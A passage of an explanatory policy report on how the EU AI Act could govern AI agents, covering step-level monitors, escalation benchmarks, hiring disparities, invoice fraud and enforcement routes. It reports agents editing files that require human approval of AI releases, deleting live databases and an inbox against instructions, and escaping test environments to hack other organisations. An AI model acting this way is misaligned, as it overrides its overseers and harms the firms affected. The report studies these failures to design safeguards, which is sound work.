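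In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tested how much it helps to track earlier steps. They had a Claude model carry out 40 office and IT tasks several times in a simulated environment, for 357 runs in total. Their monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has opened so far, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and how reversible its actions are. They used 285 runs to estimate how often each level of risk led to a violation within the next few steps. On the other 72 runs, 38 of which contained a violation, they compared the monitor with a language model that judged each step.

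| Method | Violations detected | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, each step alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model, with the three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Monitor with a running record | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The difference probably overstates the monitor's benefit. Fixed rules about tools and files determined how risky most steps were, and the monitor uses the same kind of rules, so the language model was graded against a standard that only the monitor had. The rules also cannot detect whether an email contains confidential data, which may be why all 100 runs of research and communication tasks counted as violations.

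The study does support the doubt about independence. Predictions of the agent's next risk level were right 75% of the time when they used only its current level, and 84% of the time when they used its last three levels.

### A test in which requests escalate

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that tests how agents respond when a task becomes dangerous gradually. Its 157 scenarios are set in a simulated office, where an agent can list, read and write files. A simulated employee makes a series of up to 20 requests, and changes to the files carry over from one request to the next. The early requests are usually harmless, such as summarising a procedure. A later one asks for a change that would make a file unsafe, for example by falsely certifying that someone has completed their training.

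A scenario counts as a failure only if the file ends up in the unsafe state, whatever the agent writes in its reply. The 22 scenarios with only harmless requests show whether an agent avoids failures merely by refusing to work.

Across nine models, the agents failed in 44.4% of the risky cases. They did worst in the "loss-of-control" scenarios, where the file sets the rules for how people supervise an AI system, such as requiring human approval before a release.

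| Model | Failures in all risky scenarios | Failures in loss-of-control scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.9% | 100% |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 87.2% | 100% |
| Devstral 2512 | 50.6% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.7% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 37.8% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.0% | 70% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 23.1% | 100% |
| GLM 5.1 | 20.6% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.5% | 80% |

In scenarios based on the AI Act's high-risk fields, GLM 5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest failure rate, at 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite failed every time. Each model attempted each scenario only once, and several of the nine models are small and cheap, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest agents available in December 2026.

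The software around the model also affects the failure rate. GPT-5.3 Codex's rate fell from 23.1% to 3.8% when it ran in OpenAI's own Codex software. But it also made changes in only 6.4% of the harmless cases, compared with 91.9% before, so most of the apparent gain in safety came from the model making no changes at all.

The benchmark is weaker evidence against action-level checks than its name suggests, because every failure it counts is an identifiable edit to a file. Bisconti and colleagues say that fairly standard controls, such as write filters and human approval for changes to important files, should reduce the risk. For example, a rule that no agent may change an approval procedure without a person's consent would stop such an edit regardless of what came before it. The gradual build-up seems to affect whether the model attempts the edit. Failures were less common when the risky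 request came first, but those tests used different scenarios, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the build-up.

Bisconti and colleagues conclude that, under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems should treat gradual escalation as foreseeable misuse. Providers should test whole sequences of requests, keep logs that reveal harmful sequences, and put approval rules where the agent cannot edit them. If an agent rewrites the rules that constrain it, the change may be a substantial modification that requires a new assessment.

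The advice to keep controls out of the agent's reach follows directly from the results. The duty to test sequences of actions is an interpretation of general provisions on risk management and robustness, and according to the paper, the draft technical standards contain no explicit method for such tests. The paper's legal reasoning resembles that of Nannini and colleagues, but four people worked on both papers, so the similarity is not independent support.

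### A disparity across 20 rankings

Discrimination is a better example of harm that no single action shows. Suppose an employer fills 20 similar jobs in a year with the help of configuration C. For each job, C ranks 40 applicants, 20 men and 20 women, and the manager interviews the top five.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 400 |
| Interviews | 62 | 38 |
| Selection rate | 15.5% | 9.5% |

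Women are selected at 61% of the rate for men. If the ranking had nothing to do with sex, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 1.5% of cases.

All 20 lists could look normal. A typical list has three men and two women in the top five, and even a fair system would put four or more men there in about one ranking in six. A manager who reviewed every list carefully could approve all of them in good faith.

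In US law this is called disparate impact, which Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) explains as a neutral policy that disproportionately affects a protected group. Federal guidelines have long treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. C's 61% would fail that test. But the test is useless for a single ranking in this example, because five places cannot be divided equally between the sexes. Even the most balanced list, with three people of one sex and two of the other, gives a ratio of 67%, which is also below four-fifths.

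The guidelines may soon be rescinded, but the arithmetic does not depend on any country's law. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) called the interpretation of civil rights law behind them unconstitutional, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review. Daily Report expects employers to remain liable for disparate impact even without the guidelines.

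### Several agents, each within its limits

Suppose a firm has three branches, each with its own copy of configuration D, and all three copies pay from one account containing €10,000. Each copy has a genuine €4,000 invoice from a known supplier. The copies check the balance at the same moment, find enough money and pay. The payments total €12,000 and overdraw the account, although each one passed every check.

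Kaptein and colleagues give an example from a financial institution that must keep its advisers' confidential information away from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each action is permitted, but together the actions may mix information that the institution has to keep apart.

The effects can be much larger when the agents belong to different companies. A policy brief from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, describes how trading algorithms temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes, although no individual system malfunctioned.

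Copies of one agent can also concentrate harm on a particular person. Suppose an applicant has a 20% chance of an interview at each of ten employers. If the employers decide independently, the chance of ten rejections is about 11%. If all ten use C and it judges the applicant the same way each time, the chance is 80%. Each rejection may be defensible, and no employer can tell from its own records that the other nine also rejected the applicant.

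### Checks that use the history of a task

One response is to rate whole sequences of actions instead of single actions. According to *PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark with 1,139 sequences, the main problem with this is that the verdict usually comes after the sequence has ended. By then, B has already sent the price calculation.

The software can instead judge the next action along with the steps that led to it. In *ToolSafe* (2026), the checking model receives the user's request, all earlier steps with their results, and the proposed action before it takes effect. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) builds a similar safeguard into the agent's own model, so that the model is meant to end the task instead of generating the harmful command. A separate check seems safer as a legal requirement, because it can still block the action if the agent's model fails.

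Kaptein and colleagues show that such a check can be simple. The software can keep a few values instead of rereading the whole history at each step. These could include the highest sensitivity of any data opened so far, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps. Whenever the agent is about to send something outside the firm, one rule computes a score by dividing the highest sensitivity so far by the maximum on the scale. If the price calculation has a sensitivity of 4 out of 5, B's reply to the supplier scores 0.8, but it would score zero if B had opened nothing sensitive.

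If several rules apply, with violation probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the chance that the action breaks at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)…

With a second rule at 0.1, B's reply would score 0.82. The formula treats the rules as independent, so two rules that detect the same leak would count it twice. The paper reports no experiments, and two of its three authors are affiliated with a software vendor.

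This method still classifies actions, so it does not require classifying the system, but it may need to consider purpose. In the tests by Dhodapkar and Pishori, agents doing research and communication tasks had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps once they had reached even a mild level of risk. For programming and system administration, the chance stayed below 5% at every level. A single threshold would suit neither group, so the software has to identify what kind of task the agent is doing.

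Someone also has to decide when a task ends. Once an agent has read a confidential file, the recorded sensitivity cannot go back down. If B kept one record all week, it would soon need approval for every outgoing email, and the employee would tire of reading the requests. If the record restarted with each task, B could read the price calculation in one task, save it in long-term memory and send it in the next.

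### Limits on totals

Cumulative limits, like those on small payments without an identity check, work well for harm that adds up. The three copies of D could reserve money in a shared ledger before paying. After two reservations of €4,000, only €2,000 of the limit would remain, and the third payment would have to wait. This only requires counting what the copies spend, not assessing D as a whole.

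A limit on losses would also have helped with the office vending machine that Claude ran for Anthropic. Gardhouse and colleagues stress that the failure was not a single wrong output. A month of selling metal cubes below cost adds up to a loss, even though one such sale is a reasonable promotion. The shop's software could have stopped the discounts once losses reached a fixed amount.

Totals are less useful when the harm has no common unit or crosses company boundaries. Finding harm in C's rankings requires comparing groups of applicants, not just adding up the rankings. One firm's ledger also omits trades made by other firms' algorithms, so only an institution that all the trades pass through, such as a stock exchange, could set a combined limit.

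Kaptein and colleagues propose an organisation-wide risk budget, which caps the expected number of violations across all the firm's agents. A budget of 0.1 would cover 200 tasks that each have a 0.05% chance of a violation. The budget applies to the whole organisation rather than to one system, but it depends on scores for individual actions.

### Audits and linked components

Periodic statistical audits are the only one of these replies that would reveal C's 62 interviews for men and 38 for women. They openly reintroduce a judgement about the system, because the disparity is a property of C rather than of any single ranking, and the remedy is to change C. The AI Act already handles bias at this level. Nannini and colleagues list a planned European standard on bias management, which covers bias tests and fairness measures, among the standards for high-risk systems as a whole.

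As with D's payment errors, the software company would have to combine results from many customers, because a firm that fills two jobs a year would need ten years to collect 20 rankings. The company would also need to know each applicant's group, and this data can be hard to get. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reports that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted in July to stop requiring larger employers to report the sex, race and ethnicity of their staff. Those reports cover employees, not applicants, but without them outsiders would have one fewer source for comparison.

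A disparity also needs an explanation before anyone can call it discrimination. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of that commission, argues that the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. The gap may be justified if C favours applicants with a licence that the job legally requires, but the employer will find it much harder to defend if C marks people down for career breaks. An end-of-year audit comes too late for most applicants, so the provider should also test C on invented applications before selling it.

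Treating linked components as one system is the purest form of system-level classification. The European Commission would do this for agents whose linked actions serve an intended high-risk purpose. Bisconti and colleagues fear that this could bring all general-purpose models into the high-risk class, but the Commission's draft covers systems that someone has configured for a listed use, not the models inside them. The approach would help where four agents carry out one recruitment process, but not with the three copies of D or the trading algorithms, because they serve no listed use, however closely they interact.

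### One irreversible act

Judging the system as a whole has the opposite weakness, because a good overall record can hide a single disastrous action. GPT-5.3 Codex avoided more than three-quarters of the failures in *Boiling the Frog*, yet it failed every loss-of-control scenario. A risk budget has the same flaw if it only counts violations. If every other task were risk-free, a budget of 0.1 would permit one task with a 10% chance of deleting the firm's customer database. Kaptein and colleagues note that a firm could add the cost of each violation to the calculation, but it would need to estimate that cost in advance.

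Bisconti and colleagues cite two reported cases of this kind. A coding agent from Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and companies, and another agent deleted the database and backups of the company PocketOS. A statistical audit would have counted each deletion as one bad action among a great many good ones. A rule that no agent may delete a live database without a person's approval could have prevented both, without requiring any record of earlier steps.

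The software between the agent and the tool has to enforce such a rule. In a third case in the same paper, an agent reportedly began deleting a Meta researcher's inbox even though the researcher had told it to wait for approval.

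## Who would carry the duties, and how they could enter the AI Act

Someone has to build the software that stops dangerous actions, set its limits and keep its records. At least four companies influence what configuration D, the office assistant that pays invoices, does with a customer's money. The AI Act does not oblige any of them to limit the assistant's payments. Several changes could create that obligation, but most would apply only to high-risk systems or the underlying models.

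### One forged invoice and four companies

Suppose a fraudster emails an accountancy firm an invoice that names a real furniture supplier but gives a new account number. The firm has switched off D's approval step to save time. D finds a purchase order for the same amount and pays the fraudster €8,000.

| Company | What it knows | What it could have done | Its duties under the AI Act now |
|---|---|---|---|
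| Laboratory (model provider) | How easily forged text misleads the model | Train the model to flag such text | Document the model; manage systemic risk if the model has any |
| Software company (agent provider) | D's tools and the checks around them | Allow payments only to known accounts | Disclose that D is a machine; support its staff's AI literacy |
| Accountancy firm (deployer) | Its suppliers and their usual invoices | Keep the approval step | Support its staff's AI literacy |
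| Payment service (tool operator) | The payee's name, the account number and the amount | Refuse the payment | None |

The laboratory does not know that the software company has connected the model to a payment service. The laboratory must describe the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, but Gardhouse and colleagues consider the required disclosures too general for anyone who has to oversee an agent closely. The duty to manage systemic risk does not cover this case, because a fraud against one accountancy firm is far too small to be a systemic risk.

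The software company could have done the most in advance. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that only model providers have to address malicious misuse, while makers of agents have general cybersecurity duties at most. Those duties apply only to high-risk systems. The attacks they list, such as data poisoning, do not expressly include instructions hidden in an email, though they do include inputs designed to make a model err, which arguably covers hidden instructions. The bigger problem for D is that the cybersecurity duties do not apply.

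The accountancy firm knows its supplier and might have noticed the new account number. Its only duty concerns the AI literacy of its staff. The European Union weakened this duty in July 2026, so companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only take measures to support this. If D were high-risk, the firm would also have to monitor it, assign competent people to oversee it and follow the provider's instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this would oblige a customer to set up complex oversight. The firm would probably have to keep a single approval step on if the instructions said so.

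The payment service is the last company that can stop the money, yet it is neither a provider nor a deployer under the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues call this perhaps the thorniest part of the problem, because tools largely determine what an agent can do. The Act relies on contracts between the providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, and the Commission may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts. Payment law partly fills the gap. Banks in the euro area already have to check whether the payee's name matches the account before a transfer in euros, although the customer can proceed despite a warning. The operator of a database that an agent can delete has no comparable duty.

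Nobody has to report the payment to an authority either. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), serious incidents include serious harm to property, but €8,000 may be too little to count. In any case, only the providers of high-risk systems and of models with systemic risk have to report incidents, and they must do so once they can establish a causal link. That is difficult when several companies contributed. The laboratory could blame the missing account list, the software company could blame the disabled approval step, and the accountancy firm could blame the model.

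A sensible division would base each company's duties on what it controls. The payment service would enforce the limits, the software company would offer them and switch them on by default, and the accountancy firm would choose the amounts. The laboratory would publish how often forged invoices mislead its model, so the others would know how much to rely on it.

### What an inspector would need

To check whether such duties are met, an authority would need a current list of D's tools and permissions, a log of its actions, and access to a working copy. The software company cannot supply the whole list, because customers connect their own tools. Each log entry would have to show the proposed action, its risk class, the outcome and the name of anyone who approved it.

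National market surveillance authorities have broad legal powers. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that they can demand documents, enter business premises unannounced, take products apart and, under certain conditions, read source code. They can also order a recall or ask third parties to block the interface through which customers reach a system. The Commission's AI Office has some of the same powers over an agent if one company made both the agent and its model.

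These powers would be enough to audit configuration C, which ranks job applicants. An inspector auditing configuration D might find no logs to read, since the Act requires them only for high-risk systems.

A log also has to be searchable by software. The larger firm's version of D, with 2,000 actions a day, produces about 500,000 entries in 250 working days. If an inspector reads 300 random entries and finds no violation, the true rate is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce such a clean sample only about 5% of the time:

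0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 5%

But 1% of 500,000 is still 5,000 violations. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the inspector would have to read about 30,000 entries.

A program could search all 500,000 for payments that exceeded the limit without approval if every agent used the same log format. A common format would therefore help an authority enforce rules on amounts, recipients and approvals more than extra inspectors would. It would help much less with unfair rankings or leaked business secrets, which are harder for a program to find. The firm could edit its log, so inspectors would want to check it against the payment service's records.

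Limits on tools need even less work, because an inspector can test them by attempting a single payment. This is a strong practical reason to start with tool-based duties.

### Too few inspectors

The Act gives individuals no right to sue over violations, so its enforcement depends almost entirely on public authorities. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for using the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models had 36 people when those powers took effect in August 2026. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice for models had proposed 100. In September, AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reported that eight think tanks were asking for 160 by 2030.

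Gardhouse and colleagues compare the AI Office with METR, a private organisation that mainly evaluates the risks of advanced models acting as agents. METR had 30 people working on this subject alone. It offered technical staff $200,000 to $340,000 a year, while senior technical posts at the AI Office paid $52,000 to $109,000. The UK's AI Security Institute, also a public body, paid $126,000 to $175,000, so public service rules explain only part of the difference.

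National authorities would supervise most agents like D, because the software company and the laboratory are separate. These authorities started late. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, though the deadline was August 2025. Germany's draft law of September 2025 planned 100 posts for its national body, which would also have to advise companies and run a supervised test programme.

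Suppose half of those 100 people did nothing but inspect agents, and each inspection took one person a week. With 45 working weeks a year, they could check 2,250 agents annually. By February 2026, Stein had counted over 1,500 public tool servers that could make payments, and many agents may use the same server. An authority that tried to inspect every agent with a payment tool would soon fall behind.

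AI Founders predicts that enforcement will be selective and depend on complaints. That might work for D, since an accountancy firm would notice that €8,000 was missing. It would work badly for C, because rejected applicants rarely learn enough to complain.

### Agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations. The incidents exposed a limit of the Act unrelated to risk classes. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model or system on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers therefore consider such tests outside the Act's reach. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with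 the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The exemption is harder to claim for models that customers can already use. One of the two OpenAI models was Sol, which Stan calls a flagship. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI would struggle to describe the test as research before release. For an unreleased model, the Commission's view that duties begin with the main training run is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 2(8). One way to reconcile them would be to hold a company responsible for a badly contained test once it releases the model. The Commission could then do nothing about a model that never reached the market.

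The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies, and formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

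The Commission also depends on companies to report incidents. Soares notes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report about a May incident in which models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a code-sharing service.

A rule on actions could forbid agents to enter other people's computers, much as hacking laws forbid people to, even if no one had sold the agent. Enforcing the rule would still require software that the agent cannot get around. OpenAI's models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, so a check inside the test environment might have failed too.

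### Six ways into the law

Rules on tools or actions could enter the Act by routes that differ greatly in legal force.

| Route | Who decides | What it could contain | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | The Commission | Examples of actions that need approval, or of tools that change an agent's compliance | Not binding |
| Harmonised standards | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Log formats, limits on permissions, tests of action sequences | Voluntary, but a provider that follows them is presumed to comply |
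| Code of practice for models | Model providers and independent experts, with the AI Office | Tests of models with tools, safeguards for agents | Voluntary, with a similar presumption |
| New listed uses (Article 7) | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Further uses in the eight areas of Annex III | Binding |
| Periodic review (Article 112) | The Commission | Findings and recommendations | None until someone acts on them |
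| Amendment | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Any duty, including duties for agents outside the high-risk class | Binding |

### Guidelines

The Commission could publish guidelines fairly quickly, because it does not need Parliament's consent. The guidelines could explain which of C's actions should wait for a person's approval under Article 14, on human oversight, or when a new tool counts as a substantial modification. But they cannot give D's provider a duty that the Act does not contain.

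In early 2026, Nannini and colleagues found no guidance from the AI Office on agents, tool use or changes in behaviour at runtime. The draft classification guidelines have since included a few paragraphs on agents, mainly on when linked actions form one high-risk system.

Gardhouse and Oueslati want guidance for laboratories whose models pose systemic risk, since these laboratories' duties already apply. They ask how far a laboratory must foresee that customers will build its model into agents, and what would count as adequate protection against loss of control. They also ask who must deal with harm that arises between several agents when no single output is harmful. The code of practice recognises this risk but does not explain how to reduce it. Even a non-binding answer about who is responsible would matter, because a laboratory cannot see how other companies' agents interact and might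 otherwise assume that the problem is someone else's.

### Harmonised standards

Standards could include far more technical detail. The main drafts cover quality management, risk management, data quality, bias, cybersecurity, and accuracy and robustness. Another covers logging, transparency and human oversight. That standard could define the log fields an inspector needs for each action, and the cybersecurity standard could require that software outside the model enforce permissions.

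The standards bodies planned to finish by the end of 2026 and decided to publish six delayed drafts directly after a positive vote, without a further round. Most were still missing in October, so more delay seems likely. If the process fails, the Commission can issue its own technical rules, called common specifications.

The Future Society, a think tank, concluded in its 2025 report *Ahead of the Curve* that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Nannini and colleagues, who quote this, are somewhat more hopeful. They report that the standards bodies have publicly recognised agents as a distinct challenge, and that the draft on risk management requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness. But they too expect the standards to leave some problems unsolved. Most drafts were still confidential when they wrote, so outsiders could hardly test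 either judgement.

Gardhouse and Oueslati want the standards bodies to explain how to oversee an autonomous agent, how to manage personal data that it keeps collecting, and how to measure accuracy when a task has no single right answer. The last request may be the hardest to meet. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an agent that allocates scarce housing aid and has to balance speed, fairness and local priorities. They also note that the planned accuracy standard describes methods of measurement but sets no threshold, so providers decide what is good enough. Most members of the committee responsible come from industry.

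Clear standards would benefit C's applicants. They would do little about D, because its provider has no high-risk requirements to meet. A customer could still require a standard log or payment limit in its contract, and this may be the fastest way to spread good practice.

### The code of practice for models

The code explains how providers of models with systemic risk can meet duties that the AI Office already enforces. By the time Gardhouse and colleagues wrote, 24 companies had signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta had refused. Signatories must always examine four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also test how a model behaves when it has tools and carries out a series of actions.

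The code mentions safeguards for agents, such as ways to identify them and tools to monitor incidents, but lets each provider decide whether they are suitable. A revision could require signatories to adopt some of them. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin whom Soares interviewed, suggests that regulators clarify which measures they can require after an incident. These might include restricting a model's use of one tool, internet access, until the provider has solved the problem.

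A better code could make D's model harder to deceive, but it could not make the software company add an account list, because the company has only bought access to the model.

### New listed uses and the periodic review

Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to Annex III without amending the whole Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, a new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Paying a supplier's invoice belongs to none of the eight areas, so the Commission cannot add it. Article 7 applies to Annex III only from 2 December 2027.

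Some of the criteria would suit a law on actions. Securiti's *Article 7* lists whether people can reverse the outcome, whether those affected are in a vulnerable position, and whether other EU laws already deal with the risk. The Act also requires the Commission to consider how autonomously a system acts. But these criteria only help decide whether to list a use. Once a use is listed, every system intended for it is high-risk by default, including one that asks for approval before each irreversible step.

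Article 112, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to review the listed uses and the banned practices every year. By August 2028 it must also consider whether Annex III needs new areas, and by August 2029 it must evaluate the Act as a whole. The Commission could consider an area for agents that handle money or delete data in the 2028 review, but it could only propose adding one. A new area would also be a crude solution, because every agent in it would need a full conformity assessment even if a spending limit were enough.

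### Amending the Act

Within the AI Act, only an amendment could give D's provider a duty to limit payments. An amendment need not take years. The Commission proposed the July 2026 amendment on 19 November 2025, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026.

That amendment also contains a useful model, a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this, but a provider also violates it if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The recitals mention filters on requests and outputs at runtime as possible safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

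Lawmakers could write a milder rule for D along the same lines. If an agent can move money, and payments to fraudsters are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, its provider would have to build in reasonable safeguards, such as an account list and a daily limit. The agent's access to money would trigger the duty, so nobody would have to decide whether paying invoices is a sensitive use. Checks on single actions would be one way to meet the duty.

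The comparison is limited because sexual abuse is much graver than a lost payment between companies, and lawmakers accepted a broad ban partly for that reason. "Reasonable safeguards" is also vague, so providers would need standards to know what to build. Reopening the Act is politically risky too, since the last amendment mostly brought delays and lighter paperwork, and the next might remove more duties than it adds.

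### The dispute over reform

The Commission considers the present rules sufficient. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, largely agrees about the legal powers but told Soares that the AI Office needs political backing, money and technical expertise to use them. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute adds that requests for information are not enough to enforce the Act. For models on the market, the problem seems to be enforcement more than law. That argument is much weaker for D, because more staff would not give the AI Office the power to require a payment limit.

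Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt make the most fundamental criticism, that the Act regulates fixed technical objects (models and systems) although an agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions. Their remedies are more modest. They recommend that authorities pool the information they already receive, monitor agents continuously and hire more experts, and that governments use contract law, liability law and financial regulation. They do not propose new risk classes. Oueslati also co-wrote the 2025 report by The Future Society, where Gardhouse works too, so the criticisms of the standards and of the Act are not independent.

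Gardhouse and colleagues also discuss laws in California and New York that place stricter duties on large developers rather than on particular systems. This approach avoids the difficulty of classifying an agent but misses smaller companies. Such a law might cover the laboratory that developed D's model but not the software company that connected the model to a bank account.

Lawmakers confirmed purpose-based classification in July 2026, when they tied the definition of a safety component more closely to the provider's stated purpose. But the same amendment added a ban that departs from the purpose test, so they evidently do not see it as the only possible one. A system's purpose is also not always clear. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study from March 2023, before the Act was final, in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

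Nannini and colleagues defend the Act's technology-neutral design, but their description of agents goes beyond purpose. They hold that an agent's legal duties depend on the field it works in, the kinds of external action it takes and whose rights those actions affect. These three factors are a more useful starting point for reform than a choice between purpose and action. For C, the field and the applicants' rights justify the present class, and better standards could supply the missing detail. For D, the external action matters most, and no standard or guideline can attach a duty to it. Lawmakers would have to do that in the AI Act or, for payments, perhaps more easily in the technical standards that will accompany the new payment rules.
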